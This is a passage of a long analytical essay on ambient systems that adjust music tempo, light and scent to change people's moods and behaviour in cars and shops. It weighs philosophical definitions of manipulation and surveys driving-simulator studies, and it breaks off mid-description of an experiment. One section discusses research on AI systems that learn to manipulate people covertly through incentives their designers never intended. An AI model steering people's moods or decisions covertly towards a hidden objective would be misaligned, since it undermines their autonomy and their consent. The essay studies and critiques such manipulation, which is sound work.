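# Ambient AI that changes mood and behaviour unnoticed: manipulation, service or a matter for consent?

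## How surroundings can change mood, and what AI adds

Music, light, scent, vibration and temperature affect how people feel, and sometimes what they do, even when they pay no attention to these things. An ambient channel is any feature of the surroundings that affects people in this way. Shopkeepers and restaurant owners have used ambient channels for decades. More recently, software has begun to measure how a person is doing, or how much a shop is selling, and to keep adjusting the surroundings in response.

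Suppose a driver joins a crowded motorway, late for an appointment. A sensor on her wrist detects her pulse rising, and over the next minute the car slows her song by a few per cent to calm her. Or suppose a clothes shop plays background music through software connected to the tills. The software tries faster and slower music at different hours, compares the takings and settles on the tempo that sells most. No customer wears a sensor, and the software has no information about anyone's mood.

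Both cases are simplified, but their components exist. *Coupling the Heart to Musical Machines* (2025) presents a system that uses a simulated pulse signal to change a song's tempo as it plays. *Mood-based On-Car Music Recommendations* (Çano, Coppola and colleagues, 2020) describes a player that estimates a driver's mood from heart rate and picks tracks to relax the driver. The player changes songs but does not slow them, and the paper presents a proof of concept that was not tested on drivers. EuroShop's *Can music increase sales volume?* introduces Storemoods, a company that generates store playlists in real time with the aim of raising sales. Qsic, which sells in-store audio, advises retailers to track how spending and queues vary with tempo.

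Such systems can be seen as manipulation, meaning wrongful influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) takes this view of AI glasses that could subtly alter how a shop or car dealership looks to the wearer, or put up virtual barriers to steer the wearer away from something. A company selling the technology will probably call it a service. On its *Car Experience* page, Endel promises that the soundscapes it is developing with Mercedes-Benz's research arm will keep drivers calm and alert by adapting to speed, weather, road type and heart rate. A third view is that such influence needs consent. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that if people think a prompted action was their own idea, it is hard to call their agreement meaningful, however much information they had.

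These answers can overlap. The calming car is a service to a driver who asked for it, but it may still need her consent to read her pulse. Someone who thinks the shop manipulates its customers may also think that their permission would make this acceptable. Nobody can approve every change of tempo without paying attention to the music, so consent will usually be standing consent, meaning permission that people give once, in advance, for a stated kind of influence and purpose, and can withdraw at any time.

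### From stimulus to mood to behaviour

Psychologists describe mood along two main dimensions, arousal and valence. Arousal is how activated a person is, from drowsy to agitated, and researchers measure it by asking people or recording signs such as heart rate and skin conductance. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, independent of arousal. Someone at a concert and someone stuck in traffic may both have high arousal but opposite valence, so a fast pulse alone doesn't show whether a person's mood is pleasant.

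Most research on shops and other designed places uses these dimensions in the stimulus-organism-response model, which goes back to work by the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell in 1974. In this model, a stimulus in the surroundings changes a person's inner state, which then changes what the person does. In the car, slower music lowers arousal, which leads to gentler driving. In the shop, agreeable music raises customers' pleasure, which leads them to stay longer or buy more. But music may not change the mood, or the mood may change without affecting behaviour.

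The second link can also depend on circumstances. Sweeney and Wyber (2002), in *The role of cognitions and emotions in the music‐approach‐avoidance behavior relationship*, found that pleasure affected customers' intentions to approach a store, and that arousal added to those intentions when customers considered the store pleasant. Increasing arousal may therefore not attract customers to a store they dislike.

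Most later work dropped Mehrabian and Russell's third dimension, dominance, partly because it explained little of the variation in researchers' data. Bakker, van der Voordt and colleagues (2014), in *Pleasure, arousal, dominance*, link it to feelings of control and to how restricted people feel in what they do. They argue for bringing dominance back, which makes sense for studying unnoticed influence, because a study that records only pleasure and arousal cannot show whether people felt less in control.

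Retailers use the term "atmospherics" for designing surroundings to affect how people feel and behave, and the idea has spread well beyond shops. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Environment Becomes the Interface*, apply it to the cabins of self-driving cars. They chose light and scent for their experiment because both can affect people who are barely paying attention to them. They think music interferes with what different passengers want to do.

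Why should music change arousal at all? Three of the mechanisms that psychologists propose concern things a system can control:

- Tempo. Bodies tend to fall in with a regular beat, a process called entrainment. Strefa Psychologii Muzyki's *Acoustic driving in audiomarketing*, from the University of Warsaw, applies the idea to shoppers who are surrounded by music and pay it no attention.
- Loudness. Loud or sudden sounds trigger a fast alerting reflex, well before the listener has formed any opinion of the music.
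- Expectation. Listeners predict the next beat or chord. Surprises and delays can raise alertness, while predictable music gives it less to feed on.

Entrainment may also affect heart rate. Stanford's Scope blog describes a car seat that takes a driver's pulse from a chest band and plays the heartbeat back through the seat and speakers. Its developer, Pablo Paredes, hopes that playing a slightly different rhythm can shift the driver's heart rate towards it, though he calls the research behind this idea early.

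A system that changes people's arousal needs a target level, and the usual advice is to aim for the middle. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson reported in 1908 that mice learned a hard task best under moderate electric shocks, while stronger shocks helped on an easy task. Psychologists later generalised the result into a curve on which performance rises with arousal and then falls. Daniel Berlyne's related theory holds that people seek the level of arousal they find most comfortable, so an understimulated shopper may welcome music. The level at which someone drives best may differ from the level they enjoy.

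Designers might want music to calm drivers or to rouse them. The player that Çano and colleagues designed defaults to tender music by day, because they link relaxed moods to safe driving, and to happy music at night, to keep the driver from getting sleepy. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (2020), a review of research on drivers' emotions, adds that highly aroused drivers may pick music that reinforces that state, and that calming recommendations could break the cycle. The same reasoning that supports helping drivers also supports overruling their choice of music.

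### Four ways of not noticing

"Unnoticed" can mean at least four things, and they call for different remedies.

A person may not notice the stimulus. People often hear the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops.

A person may notice a stimulus without noticing that it is being adjusted. Many phone screens, for example, turn warmer in colour over an evening, too slowly for the owner to see the change.

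A person may not notice the effect. A diner eats faster because the restaurant is playing quick music, and puts it down to hunger.

Finally, a person may not know the purpose. A shopper may enjoy the smell of bread at the supermarket entrance and feel hungrier, without knowing that the manager vents it there to sell food. *Sony Patents Tech That Would Let You Smell Advertisements As You Drive* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a patent application for a car that detects billboards and releases a matching scent into the cabin, targeted by the passengers' age and gender. A passenger could notice the scent without connecting it with an advertiser.

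The diner's mistake is common. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people were unaware of a stimulus, of their own response, or of the link between the two. They proposed that people who explain their own behaviour mostly do not observe its causes. Instead, people name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right when the real cause is both obvious and plausible. Hunger seems a more plausible reason to eat quickly than background music does. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a customer's sincere statement that the music made no difference is weak evidence that it made none. Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, likewise asks researchers to specify whether consumers are unaware of the trigger, the mental process or its outcome. When somebody else controls the trigger, consumers may also be unaware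 that it is being adjusted, or for what purpose.

*Physiologically Driven Storytelling* (Frey, Ostrin and colleagues, 2020) sorts body-sensing systems in a similar way, by whether the sensing happens openly or in the background and by whether users know that the system may affect them. If users know about neither the sensing nor the possible effect, the paper speaks of deceiving users and places such uses outside the project's ethical scope. It accepts a system that openly monitors a pilot and adapts without the pilot realising it. It also accepts a story that senses readers in the background, if they know it may affect them. By this standard, a system avoids the charge of deception if users know either fact. The standard is lenient because neither fact tells them what the system is for.

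Most ambient influence comes from things people can consciously perceive, such as shop music and lighting. It is therefore not subliminal in the ordinary sense, which refers to stimuli too faint or brief for conscious perception. Fitzsimons, Hutchinson and colleagues (2002), in *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice*, distinguish stimuli that consumers do not consciously perceive from those they perceive but whose effects they do not notice. The slowed song in the car is of the second kind, because the driver hears the song but does not notice that it has slowed or how this affects her. The distinction matters in law, where "subliminal" has its own meaning.

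### Open loops, closed loops and what AI changes

Ambient systems are either closed-loop or open-loop. A closed-loop system measures its effect and adjusts, as a thermostat does when it heats a room to a set temperature. An open-loop system plays a fixed or scheduled stimulus whatever the person's response, as a chain store does when head office compiles one playlist for every morning. The Mercedes in TechRadar's *This Mercedes will turn off your music* is also open-loop, because the driver selects an upbeat or a serene mode and the car sets the cabin to match.

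A closed-loop system measures a person's state or behaviour and adjusts a stimulus to move that state or behaviour towards a target. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) describes a musical version in which the listener's body drives the music, which in turn influences the body. *MindMelody* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses brain signals to estimate the listener's valence and arousal, compares them with a target, generates music and measures again. Somebody has to choose the target, which is a relaxed driver for the calming car and sales for the shop. The shop's system can work without estimating mood, because the tills supply all the feedback it needs.

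Closed loops, such as thermostats, do not require AI. AI extends what they can do, starting with sensing. *BREATH* (2025) reads heart and breathing rates with radar and uses them to set the tempo and intensity of generated music. CIO reported on a Jaguar Land Rover trial that used a driver-facing camera and biometric sensors. The car could switch to calming light when it detected stress and lower the temperature when the driver yawned. Sensors that work at a distance are convenient, but they also make it easier to measure people without their knowledge.

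AI can also tailor surroundings to one person. The Jaguar Land Rover system was meant to learn each driver's preferences over time, whereas a shop's playlist has to suit everyone there. AI can also adjust surroundings constantly. A system that acts every few seconds can make changes that are each too small to notice but add up to a large one.

AI can also choose or generate music. *Democratizing Music Therapy* (2026) has a language model choose from 26 tracks with tempos between 40 and 130 beats per minute. For relaxation, it picks a track with a tempo at or slightly below the user's resting heart rate, and for exercise a faster one. With so few tracks, even the best match may fit badly. Zhang and colleagues' system instead composes new music, following a plan for tempo, density of texture and loudness.

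A system that adjusts more does not always have more influence. *Engineering Music to Slow Breathing and Invite Relaxed Physiology* (Leslie, 2019) tested ambient music that swelled and faded at one of three rates: six times a minute for everybody, 75% of each person's normal breathing rate, or in time with the person's breathing in real time. All three slowed breathing. The version set to 75% of the person's own rate had the largest effect, although it needed only one measurement at the start and then ran without feedback. The version that followed each breath was not set to a slower rate, so the result doesn't show that closed-loop systems, which keep responding to the listener, are less effective in general. But it suggests that tailoring can achieve a good deal without continuous monitoring.

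### How to read the size of an effect

Whether these effects deserve concern depends partly on how strong they are, which researchers report in two main ways. The first, the standardised mean difference (*d*), is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individuals within the groups. For example, if drivers average 72 heartbeats a minute with slow music and 75 without it, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.3. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

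A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two things go together, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. In an experiment, one of them can be whether music was playing. The usual labels for *r* are 0.1 for small, 0.3 for medium and 0.5 for large. With two groups of equal size, *d* equals 2*r* divided by the square root of 1 − *r*², so a small *r* of 0.1 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2, which is also labelled small. At higher values the labels match less closely. A medium *r* of 0.3 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.63, above the 0.5 usually labelled medium for *d*.

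*Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, 2017) pooled 66 studies of music, scent and colour in shops and similar settings. Compared with no music, music had an average effect of *r* = 0.13 on behavioural intentions, a category that covers plans to buy or return as well as actual spending. Music therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation (*r* squared). A randomly chosen customer who had heard music would score higher than one who had not about 57 times in 100, against 50 if music had no effect. For arousal, the average was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.11. Because the interval includes zero, these studies do not establish that simply playing music raises arousal, and they leave open what a change of tempo would do.

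An effect of this size is slight for one customer on one visit but can still be worth money to a chain with millions of visits. The individual studies behind that 0.13 also varied widely, with *r* ranging from −0.06 to nearly 0.40, which Roschk and colleagues take as a sign that much depends on the setting. If individual people differ as much as the studies do, a fixed playlist will suit some of them and irritate others, and a system that learns how each person responds and adapts could have a stronger effect on each of them than the average suggests.

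## When unnoticed influence is manipulation: the philosophical arguments

An influence can strongly affect someone's mood without being manipulative. Good news from a friend can lift a person's spirits more than a playlist does, and nobody would accuse the friend of manipulation. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Plenty of harmless influence also falls between the two, such as dressing smartly for a job interview, so a theory of manipulation has to explain how manipulation differs from it.

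The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle wrote and revised in 2026, separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of when and why it is wrong. In everyday speech people treat these as one question, because they usually mean to criticise whatever they call manipulation. Some philosophers prefer a morally neutral definition. On that definition, showing that a shop manipulates its customers does not yet show that it wrongs them.

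### Four definitions applied to a playlist

Much of the writing on technology follows *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. A weakness can be a bias that most people share or one person's passing state. Susser and colleagues see little wrong with a doctor's advert on a health website, but they would condemn a psychiatrist's advert that software shows only to people it identifies as possibly depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst.

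Customers in the clothes shop hear the music, but they cannot easily discover that software sets its tempo according to sales. If the music makes them more willing to buy, and the shop intends this, the shop manipulates them. Although Susser and colleagues write about "online manipulation", they extend the term to physical places with internet-connected sensors. Whether the calming car's influence is manipulation depends largely on who switched the feature on. A driver who set it up herself can easily work out why her song has slowed, but a driver whose car came with it already running, and without an explanation, cannot. The definition concerns decisions, however, so a slower pulse counts only if it changes how she drives.

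Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms people even when it benefits them, because it damages the process by which they decide. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, leaving him pleased but puzzled and suspicious about the cause. A driver who believes she has grown more patient, when her car has been soothing her, misunderstands herself in a similar way. This harm may still be worth accepting. Susser and colleagues find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates diners by putting healthy food at eye level, and they leave open whether the benefit justifies it.

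*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still uses a version of the definition, in which AI manipulation means covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. Because this version lists emotions separately from decisions, a system could count as manipulating a driver's mood without changing any of the driver's decisions.

Some manipulation is not hidden. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses a father who tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, although his tactic is obvious. In another case, a marketing expert keeps seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. Although she knows exactly how the targeting works, it makes her doubt her decision not to have children. An action can also be hidden without being manipulative.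 For example, a patient may be unaware of what a nurse does during an operation.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be hidden, it ends when the victim notices it, even though the manipulator has done nothing different. Whether the shop manipulates its customers would then depend on how alert they are. Klenk fears that governments would find it convenient to educate the public instead of restraining companies. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this problem, but Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation succeeds only while the target is unaware of it. This matters in practice for background music, because a customer may read a notice about the playlist and still respond to the tempo exactly as before. Experiments on disclosure test whether that happens.

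In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) calls a statement or action manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Secrecy is not part of this definition. He objects that such influence fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and that it may lead them to choose what is good for the manipulator instead of what is good for them. A change of tempo gives people nothing to reflect on, so both the shop and the car look manipulative. The second objection might not apply to the car, since a calmer drive is probably good for the driver.

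Applying Sunstein's definition requires deciding how much reflection is "sufficient" for a given choice, even one as minor as buying a pair of socks. Klenk objects that the definition relies on an unstated theory of appropriate influence. The definition may also cover too much. Graphic pictures of the harm smoking does may work on people's feelings without telling them anything new, yet many people would not call them manipulative.

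Barnhill argues in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think* that the definition also misses some cases. People properly respond to many things without deliberating, but a manipulator can feed such a response "bad inputs". Suppose a supermarket that bakes nothing releases an artificial smell of fresh bread. Shoppers who feel hungry and look for the bakery are not reasoning badly, because the smell of bread normally means bread. The fault lies in the false signal, not in a lack of deliberation. Sunstein, summarising his 2025 book in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation. The artificial bread smell looks like trickery, but a pleasant playlist that isn't disguised as anything else is harder to classify.

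In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. A manipulator tries to move one of these levers away from what he believes is its ideal setting for the other person. Noggle models this account on lying, since a liar asserts what he believes to be false.

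On this view, the method of influence does not determine whether it is manipulation. In a story that Noggle repeats, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. They manipulated him, because the conditioning gave him a desire that matched no reason he believed he had. But if a psychologist uses conditioning to give patients desires that fit their own beliefs about what they should do, that is therapy.

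On Noggle's theory the calming car is not manipulative, since its designers presumably think that calm suits a crowded motorway. Whether the shop is manipulative depends on what its manager believes. A manager who wants customers to enjoy themselves while they look around does not manipulate them, but one who plays cheerful music so that they will pay less attention to prices does, even if the songs are the same. Moods are harder to fit into the theory than emotions. Noggle judges emotions partly by the beliefs behind them, so joy at good news is fitting if the news is true. Contentment caused by background music need not be about anything, so it is hard to say when it is unfitting. His point about attention still applies, because a mood can make a price seem less important than it is.

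This account has difficulty with sincere influencers. Gillian Brock put to Noggle the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion to sell something he believes in. Noggle replies that this advertiser may act wrongly in other ways but does not manipulate anyone, just as a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat does not lie. By the same reasoning, a music company that has convinced itself that customers ought to feel carefree cannot manipulate them by making them feel that way. Outsiders would also struggle to apply the test, because they would need to know what the influencer thought appropriate and what effect he expected. Noggle concludes that encouraging people to examine their own intentions will work better than blame or punishment.

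In Klenk's definition, someone manipulates a person if he aims to make that person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. Such reasons may well exist even if the method doesn't reveal them. A father who distracts a toddler while putting on her coat knows that it is cold outside, but the distraction does not show her this. Klenk first called the attitude "careless", but changed the word to "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) because manipulators often plan with great care.

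On Klenk's account, the shop's music clearly counts as manipulation, because the software picks whichever tempo sells most and the tempo reveals nothing about the clothes. More surprisingly, the calming car's music counts too. The driver may have excellent reasons to calm down, but a slower song does not make her aware of them. Playing tenser music as the road iced over would be easier to defend, because the tension might draw her attention to a real danger. Most background music, including soothing music in a dentist's waiting room, cannot be defended this way. Klenk accepts that manipulation in his neutral sense is often permissible, so meeting his test does not settle whether anyone has done wrong. He also names the risk of an overly broad definition as a challenge for applying it to generative AI.

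Some philosophers have given up on a single definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulation has no strict boundaries. He thinks people see influence as manipulation when it seems to operate a person like a mechanism. This impression is stronger when the influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has unwanted effects or departs from what people expect in the situation. A closed-loop system that regulates a driver's arousal fits this description almost literally. But Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to put one another at ease. A car that operates its driver in this way therefore does not necessarily wrong her.

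Susser and colleagues think manipulation takes away people's autonomy, their capacity to make their own decisions. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy instead of assuming it. Farina's argument in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* applies directly to mood. Emotions help people deliberate, on some theories by making their values stand out, so a system that can induce emotions can interfere with deliberation. Her main argument concerns systems that recognise emotions accurately and predict the behaviour that follows. She thinks it also applies to weaker systems, but how much they interfere must depend on how strongly they can influence people. If their effects were as small as the average effects found in studies of shop music,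 they would influence decisions slightly without controlling them.

### Using people's associations and changing them

Poljanšek's *Pulling Our Strings* is closer to ambient influence than these general theories, because it is about atmosphere. He begins with a nightclub DJ, who reads the mood of a crowd and picks the next record to change it. Over time, a good DJ also changes how people listen, so that they enjoy rhythms new to them. Clubbers choose to expose themselves to this influence. Poljanšek thinks AI systems increasingly influence people in both ways without their notice or consent, and he calls such systems "dark DJs".

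Poljanšek's explanation is that an atmosphere consists partly of associations. People who see a beach may involuntarily think of palm trees and cocktails, and a scent can bring back a person or a whole period of life. These associations depend on what he calls a person's background, meaning the conditions that shape experience without appearing in it. Those conditions come at least partly from upbringing and culture.

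"Background hijacking" uses the associations a person already has. Poljanšek takes an old example from the critic Roland Barthes: French advertising that showed tomatoes and spaghetti to evoke a ready-made feeling of Italy. Software can also choose whom to target and when. Poljanšek cites the Facebook whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams, who wrote that the company tracked when teenage girls deleted selfies so that it could show them a beauty advert at that moment.

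"Background entrapment" slowly changes the associations themselves through repeated exposure. Poljanšek suggests that a cheerful person could become more insecure or aggressive in this way. He finds entrapment more troubling than hijacking because it alters how people experience situations. Someone who has changed in this way may also have lost the outlook that would have made the change alarming to them.

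Poljanšek's examples of AI at work are mostly feeds of posts, pictures and videos. The idea of hijacking also applies well to sounds and smells that have acquired a meaning, such as carols in November or the smell of bread. It applies less well to tempo and loudness, because entrainment and the reflex response to sudden sounds seem to need little cultural learning. Musical expectation falls in between, since listeners learn the patterns of a style. Poljanšek mentions people who can anticipate the chorus of a song they have never heard.

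Entrapment requires many hours with the same person, which is possible in a car, at home or through headphones, but not in a clothes shop that someone visits twice a year. A driver whose car soothes her every evening might come to find ordinary driving unpleasant, though Poljanšek offers no measurements of any such change from sound or light. He recommends that people form new habits of paying attention to atmosphere. This may help someone notice that a feed has turned gloomy, but it would do little against a song that slows by less than a listener can hear.

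### Systems that nobody intends to manipulate

The shop's owner may have thought about sales and never about mood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses such cases, where a system might learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it. The paper examines four properties that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

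To find a system's incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to influence something if a path runs from the system's actions, through that thing, to its reward. For the shop, the path might be:

tempo → customers' mood → purchases → reward

If this diagram is correct, the software has an incentive to change moods even though it holds no information about them. But slow music might raise sales simply because customers walk more slowly and see more clothes. In that case, the path from music to sales would not run through mood, and the software would have no incentive to change moods. Reading the program cannot show which diagram is right, because that depends on how shoppers respond to music.

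An incentive is only an opportunity, and a system with too little data or training may never act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider intent separately. They count a system as intending a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that it has a mind. One definition they review, by Hal Ashton, has four conditions:

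1. The system had alternative actions.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits the system.

Suppose the shop's software predicts the takings for each tempo and picks the tempo with the highest. It meets all four conditions with respect to sales, so it counts as intending to increase them. It does not count as intending to change anyone's mood, because it cannot observe moods. The calming car can count as intending to slow the driver's pulse, because it measures it. Oddly, this means the shop could make its effect on mood intended by adding a mood sensor, without changing the music, and a company could avoid the charge of intent by measuring less.

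A test proposed by Zachary Kenton and co-workers, and reported by Carroll and colleagues, avoids this problem. It treats a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. If fast music began to bring in more sales than slow music, the shop's software would switch to it, whereas a fixed playlist would stay the same. An outside investigator could test this by feeding the software altered sales figures. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise uses intent to distinguish manipulation that happens by chance from a systematic pattern aimed at an outcome.

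Klenk says an optimiser can manipulate without anyone intending it. He replaces intention with function, and the function of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm is to keep people watching, whether or not it gives them a reason to. Noggle's definition implies the opposite, because it requires someone with a view of what the customers ought to feel. Susser and colleagues also require intention, but the owner may supply it, since she set the software to raise sales. In an argument that Carroll and colleagues mention, Marcia Baron holds that manipulators need not be aware of an intention to manipulate, as long as they pursue an aim and are reckless about how to achieve it. An owner who tells a machine to raise sales and never asks how it does so fits this description well, so the lack of a plan to manipulate is a weak excuse. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for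 what their systems do.

They define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They suggest that people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it are being persuaded, and that those who know about it but do not agree are being coerced. This division leaves out familiar cases, such as a customer who knows that a shop's music encourages spending, dislikes it and stays because she needs a coat. She has not agreed to the influence, but nobody has forced her either. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people can be mistaken about how a system works, and asking them about a particular effect may prompt them to say that they noticed it.

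To decide whether a system has harmed someone, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a playlist, the alternative might be silence, a random playlist or the music of the shop next door, and the conclusion could depend on which they choose. Some researchers define a "delicate state" as the parts of a person that a system should have no incentive to change, and Carroll and colleagues include moods among the examples. Designers could apply this idea to the shop by penalising the software for influencing mood or by restricting the tempos it may use, but they could not apply it to the calming car, because its purpose is to change a mood.

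Carroll and colleagues recognise this difficulty in another setting. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe, and a person could meaningfully ask a recommender system to influence her to learn more mathematics. They suggest asking people how they would like a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. A company may have little interest in acting on the answers if doing so would cost it money.

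### The case for calling it a service

If the driver bought the calming feature, likes it and would miss it, it sounds perverse to say that the car manipulates her. People put on fast music to clean the house and quiet music to fall asleep, and they rarely ask whether the music gives them good reasons for how they feel. If they may change their own moods this way, surely they may also pay for a machine that does it better.

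People who choose their own music, however, also choose the mood they want and can stop when it no longer suits them. Losing that control seems to bother people even when a device has little effect. *Designing for Affective Augmentation* (El Ali, 2023) describes a prototype that added vibration, warmth and cold to news videos. The 20 people who tried it rated the news as equally pleasant and intense with and without the stimulation, and were more comfortable without it. Some still felt that it threatened their control over their emotional reactions, which El Ali discusses as "emotional hijacking". Others thought it could help neutralise negative emotions if they could control it. El Ali adds that the unease might have remained little more than an afterthought if interviews had not prompted people to reflect. The study is too small to show how common this reaction is, but it suggests that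 a lack of complaints is poor evidence of acceptance.

A deeper defence comes from the philosophy of mind. People use diaries and shopping lists so they don't have to remember everything, and philosophers call such external supports scaffolding. Giovanna Colombetti and Joel Krueger argue that feelings have scaffolding too, because people arrange rooms, choose clothes and play music to reach or keep a mood. If they are right, moods have always depended on surroundings, and a car that steadies a driver's mood resembles a diary that supports her memory. She need not attend to this support constantly, since a diary would also be of little use if she had to double-check every entry.

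Ryan Timms and David Spurrett reply that scaffolding can be hostile. The same readiness to rely on outside support lets others design supports that serve themselves at the user's expense, as in Timms and Spurrett's example of gambling machines. A diary would be hostile in this sense if a supermarket could secretly add items to its shopping lists. The trick would work because the owner still trusted her diary. Farina, citing Colombetti, adds that control over their surroundings helps people control their emotions, and that people without such control lose this ability. The analogy with memory therefore supports the car if the driver sets the target, but it gives little support to the shop, where customers can control the music only by leaving. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* sets a similar condition for AI glasses, endorsing changes to the wearer's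 surroundings only if they serve the wearer's own interests.

People can also bind themselves in advance. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A driver who knows that traffic makes her angry might, while she is calm, ask her car to influence her mood later without telling her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution seems to support her autonomy, although it would have been better to find another way. The case for the car's influence is stronger, because the driver asked for it.

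Her earlier wishes may not always deserve priority, though. Anger is sometimes justified, and a driver who has just learned that her employer cheated her may not want her car to calm her. Ulysses told his crew to ignore him if he begged for release, and the arrangement worked only because they did. The driver can revoke her standing consent, which protects her when she is angry but weakens the promise she made to herself. If she does not notice the car calming her, however, nothing prompts her to revoke it. Occasional reminders, or the questions afterwards that Carroll and colleagues suggest, would help. Permission to calm her also does not cover making her more receptive to adverts.

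A last defence is that no surroundings are neutral. Poljanšek observes that people rarely encounter a situation without an atmosphere, and even silence in a shop can make customers self-conscious. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so its manager may as well put the healthy food there.

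The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the story of Jones to answer the argument that deliberate influence is acceptable because some influence is unavoidable. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train, where he is bound to bump into other passengers. He uses this as cover to shove a rival candidate out just as the doors close. The inevitability of bumping does not excuse the shove. Similarly, a shop must have either some music or none, but that does not entitle it to pick whatever makes customers spend more freely. The story has limits, because Jones does wrong by harming his rival, and choosing deliberately is not wrong in itself. A manager who picks music that the staff can bear all day also chooses deliberately. Critics of ambient systems therefore cannot demand neutral surroundings, but they can object to what a particular system aims at.

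### Questions for the evidence

The definitions disagree most about the cases that matter here, and Barnhill, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, suggests a way to proceed without settling on one. She recommends identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. For ambient systems, this leads to four questions:

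- **Is the effect real?** If changing the tempo does not alter mood or behaviour, the shop can at most attempt to manipulate its customers, and the car maker is selling a service that does not work.
- **Do people notice it?** Studies need to ask separately about the music, the adjustment, the effect and the purpose.
- **Whose aim does it serve?** A driver may choose calm for herself, while a shop chooses sales on its customers' behalf.
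- **Can people refuse it?** The driver can switch the feature off and a customer can leave, but a shop assistant has to listen for the whole shift.

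## Experiments on music, arousal and driving

The calming car can work only if slower music lowers drivers' arousal and lower arousal improves their driving. Researchers have tested both links, mostly in simulators, where volunteers use a steering wheel and pedals to drive through a scene on a screen.

### Faster music and faster driving

Much of the later work responds to Brodsky's *The effects of music tempo on simulated driving performance and vehicular control* (2001). Brodsky expected fast music to raise drivers' heart rates, shorten their lap times and increase their traffic violations. Brodsky's sample was small, with 20 people whose average age was 32.6, according to Li, Chen and Zhang's *Effect of Music Tempo on Long-Distance Driving* (2019). Participants drove in silence and with slow (40 to 70 beats a minute), moderate (85 to 110) and fast (over 120) music.

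People drove faster as the music's tempo rose, and they ran red lights, crossed lanes and had collisions most often with fast music. Their estimates of their own speed also rose with the tempo, so they apparently had some idea that they were going faster, though they may not have put it down to the music.

Navarro and Reynaud point out in *Impact of Music Tempo on Simulated Driving Performance* that heart rate did not differ significantly between Brodsky's conditions. The experiment therefore links tempo to driving but does not show that arousal explains the link. Brodsky's explanation is that faster music packs more events into each minute, and processing them leaves less attention for the road. If that is right, a car would need to monitor the driver's attention rather than arousal to detect this effect.

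Navarro and Reynaud also criticise the design. Brodsky varied the tempo by playing different tracks, which also differed in other musical properties and in the emotions they aroused, so tempo may not have caused the results. The drivers also went well over the speed limit, averaging about 132 km/h with slow music, 136 with moderate music and 140 with fast music, on simulated roads where the limit was 50 km/h in town and about 105 on the motorway. People who drive like that are probably treating the simulation as a game, and it is hard to know whether the 8 km/h difference between slow and fast music would appear on a real road.

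### Whether music changes a driver's arousal

To isolate the effect of tempo, Navarro and Reynaud asked 24 drivers, with an average age of 22, to each bring a favourite track. Each person drove four times: in silence, with the original track, with a version 10% faster, and with a version 10% slower, both at the original pitch. This experiment is the closest of these to the calming car, which slows a song by a few per cent.

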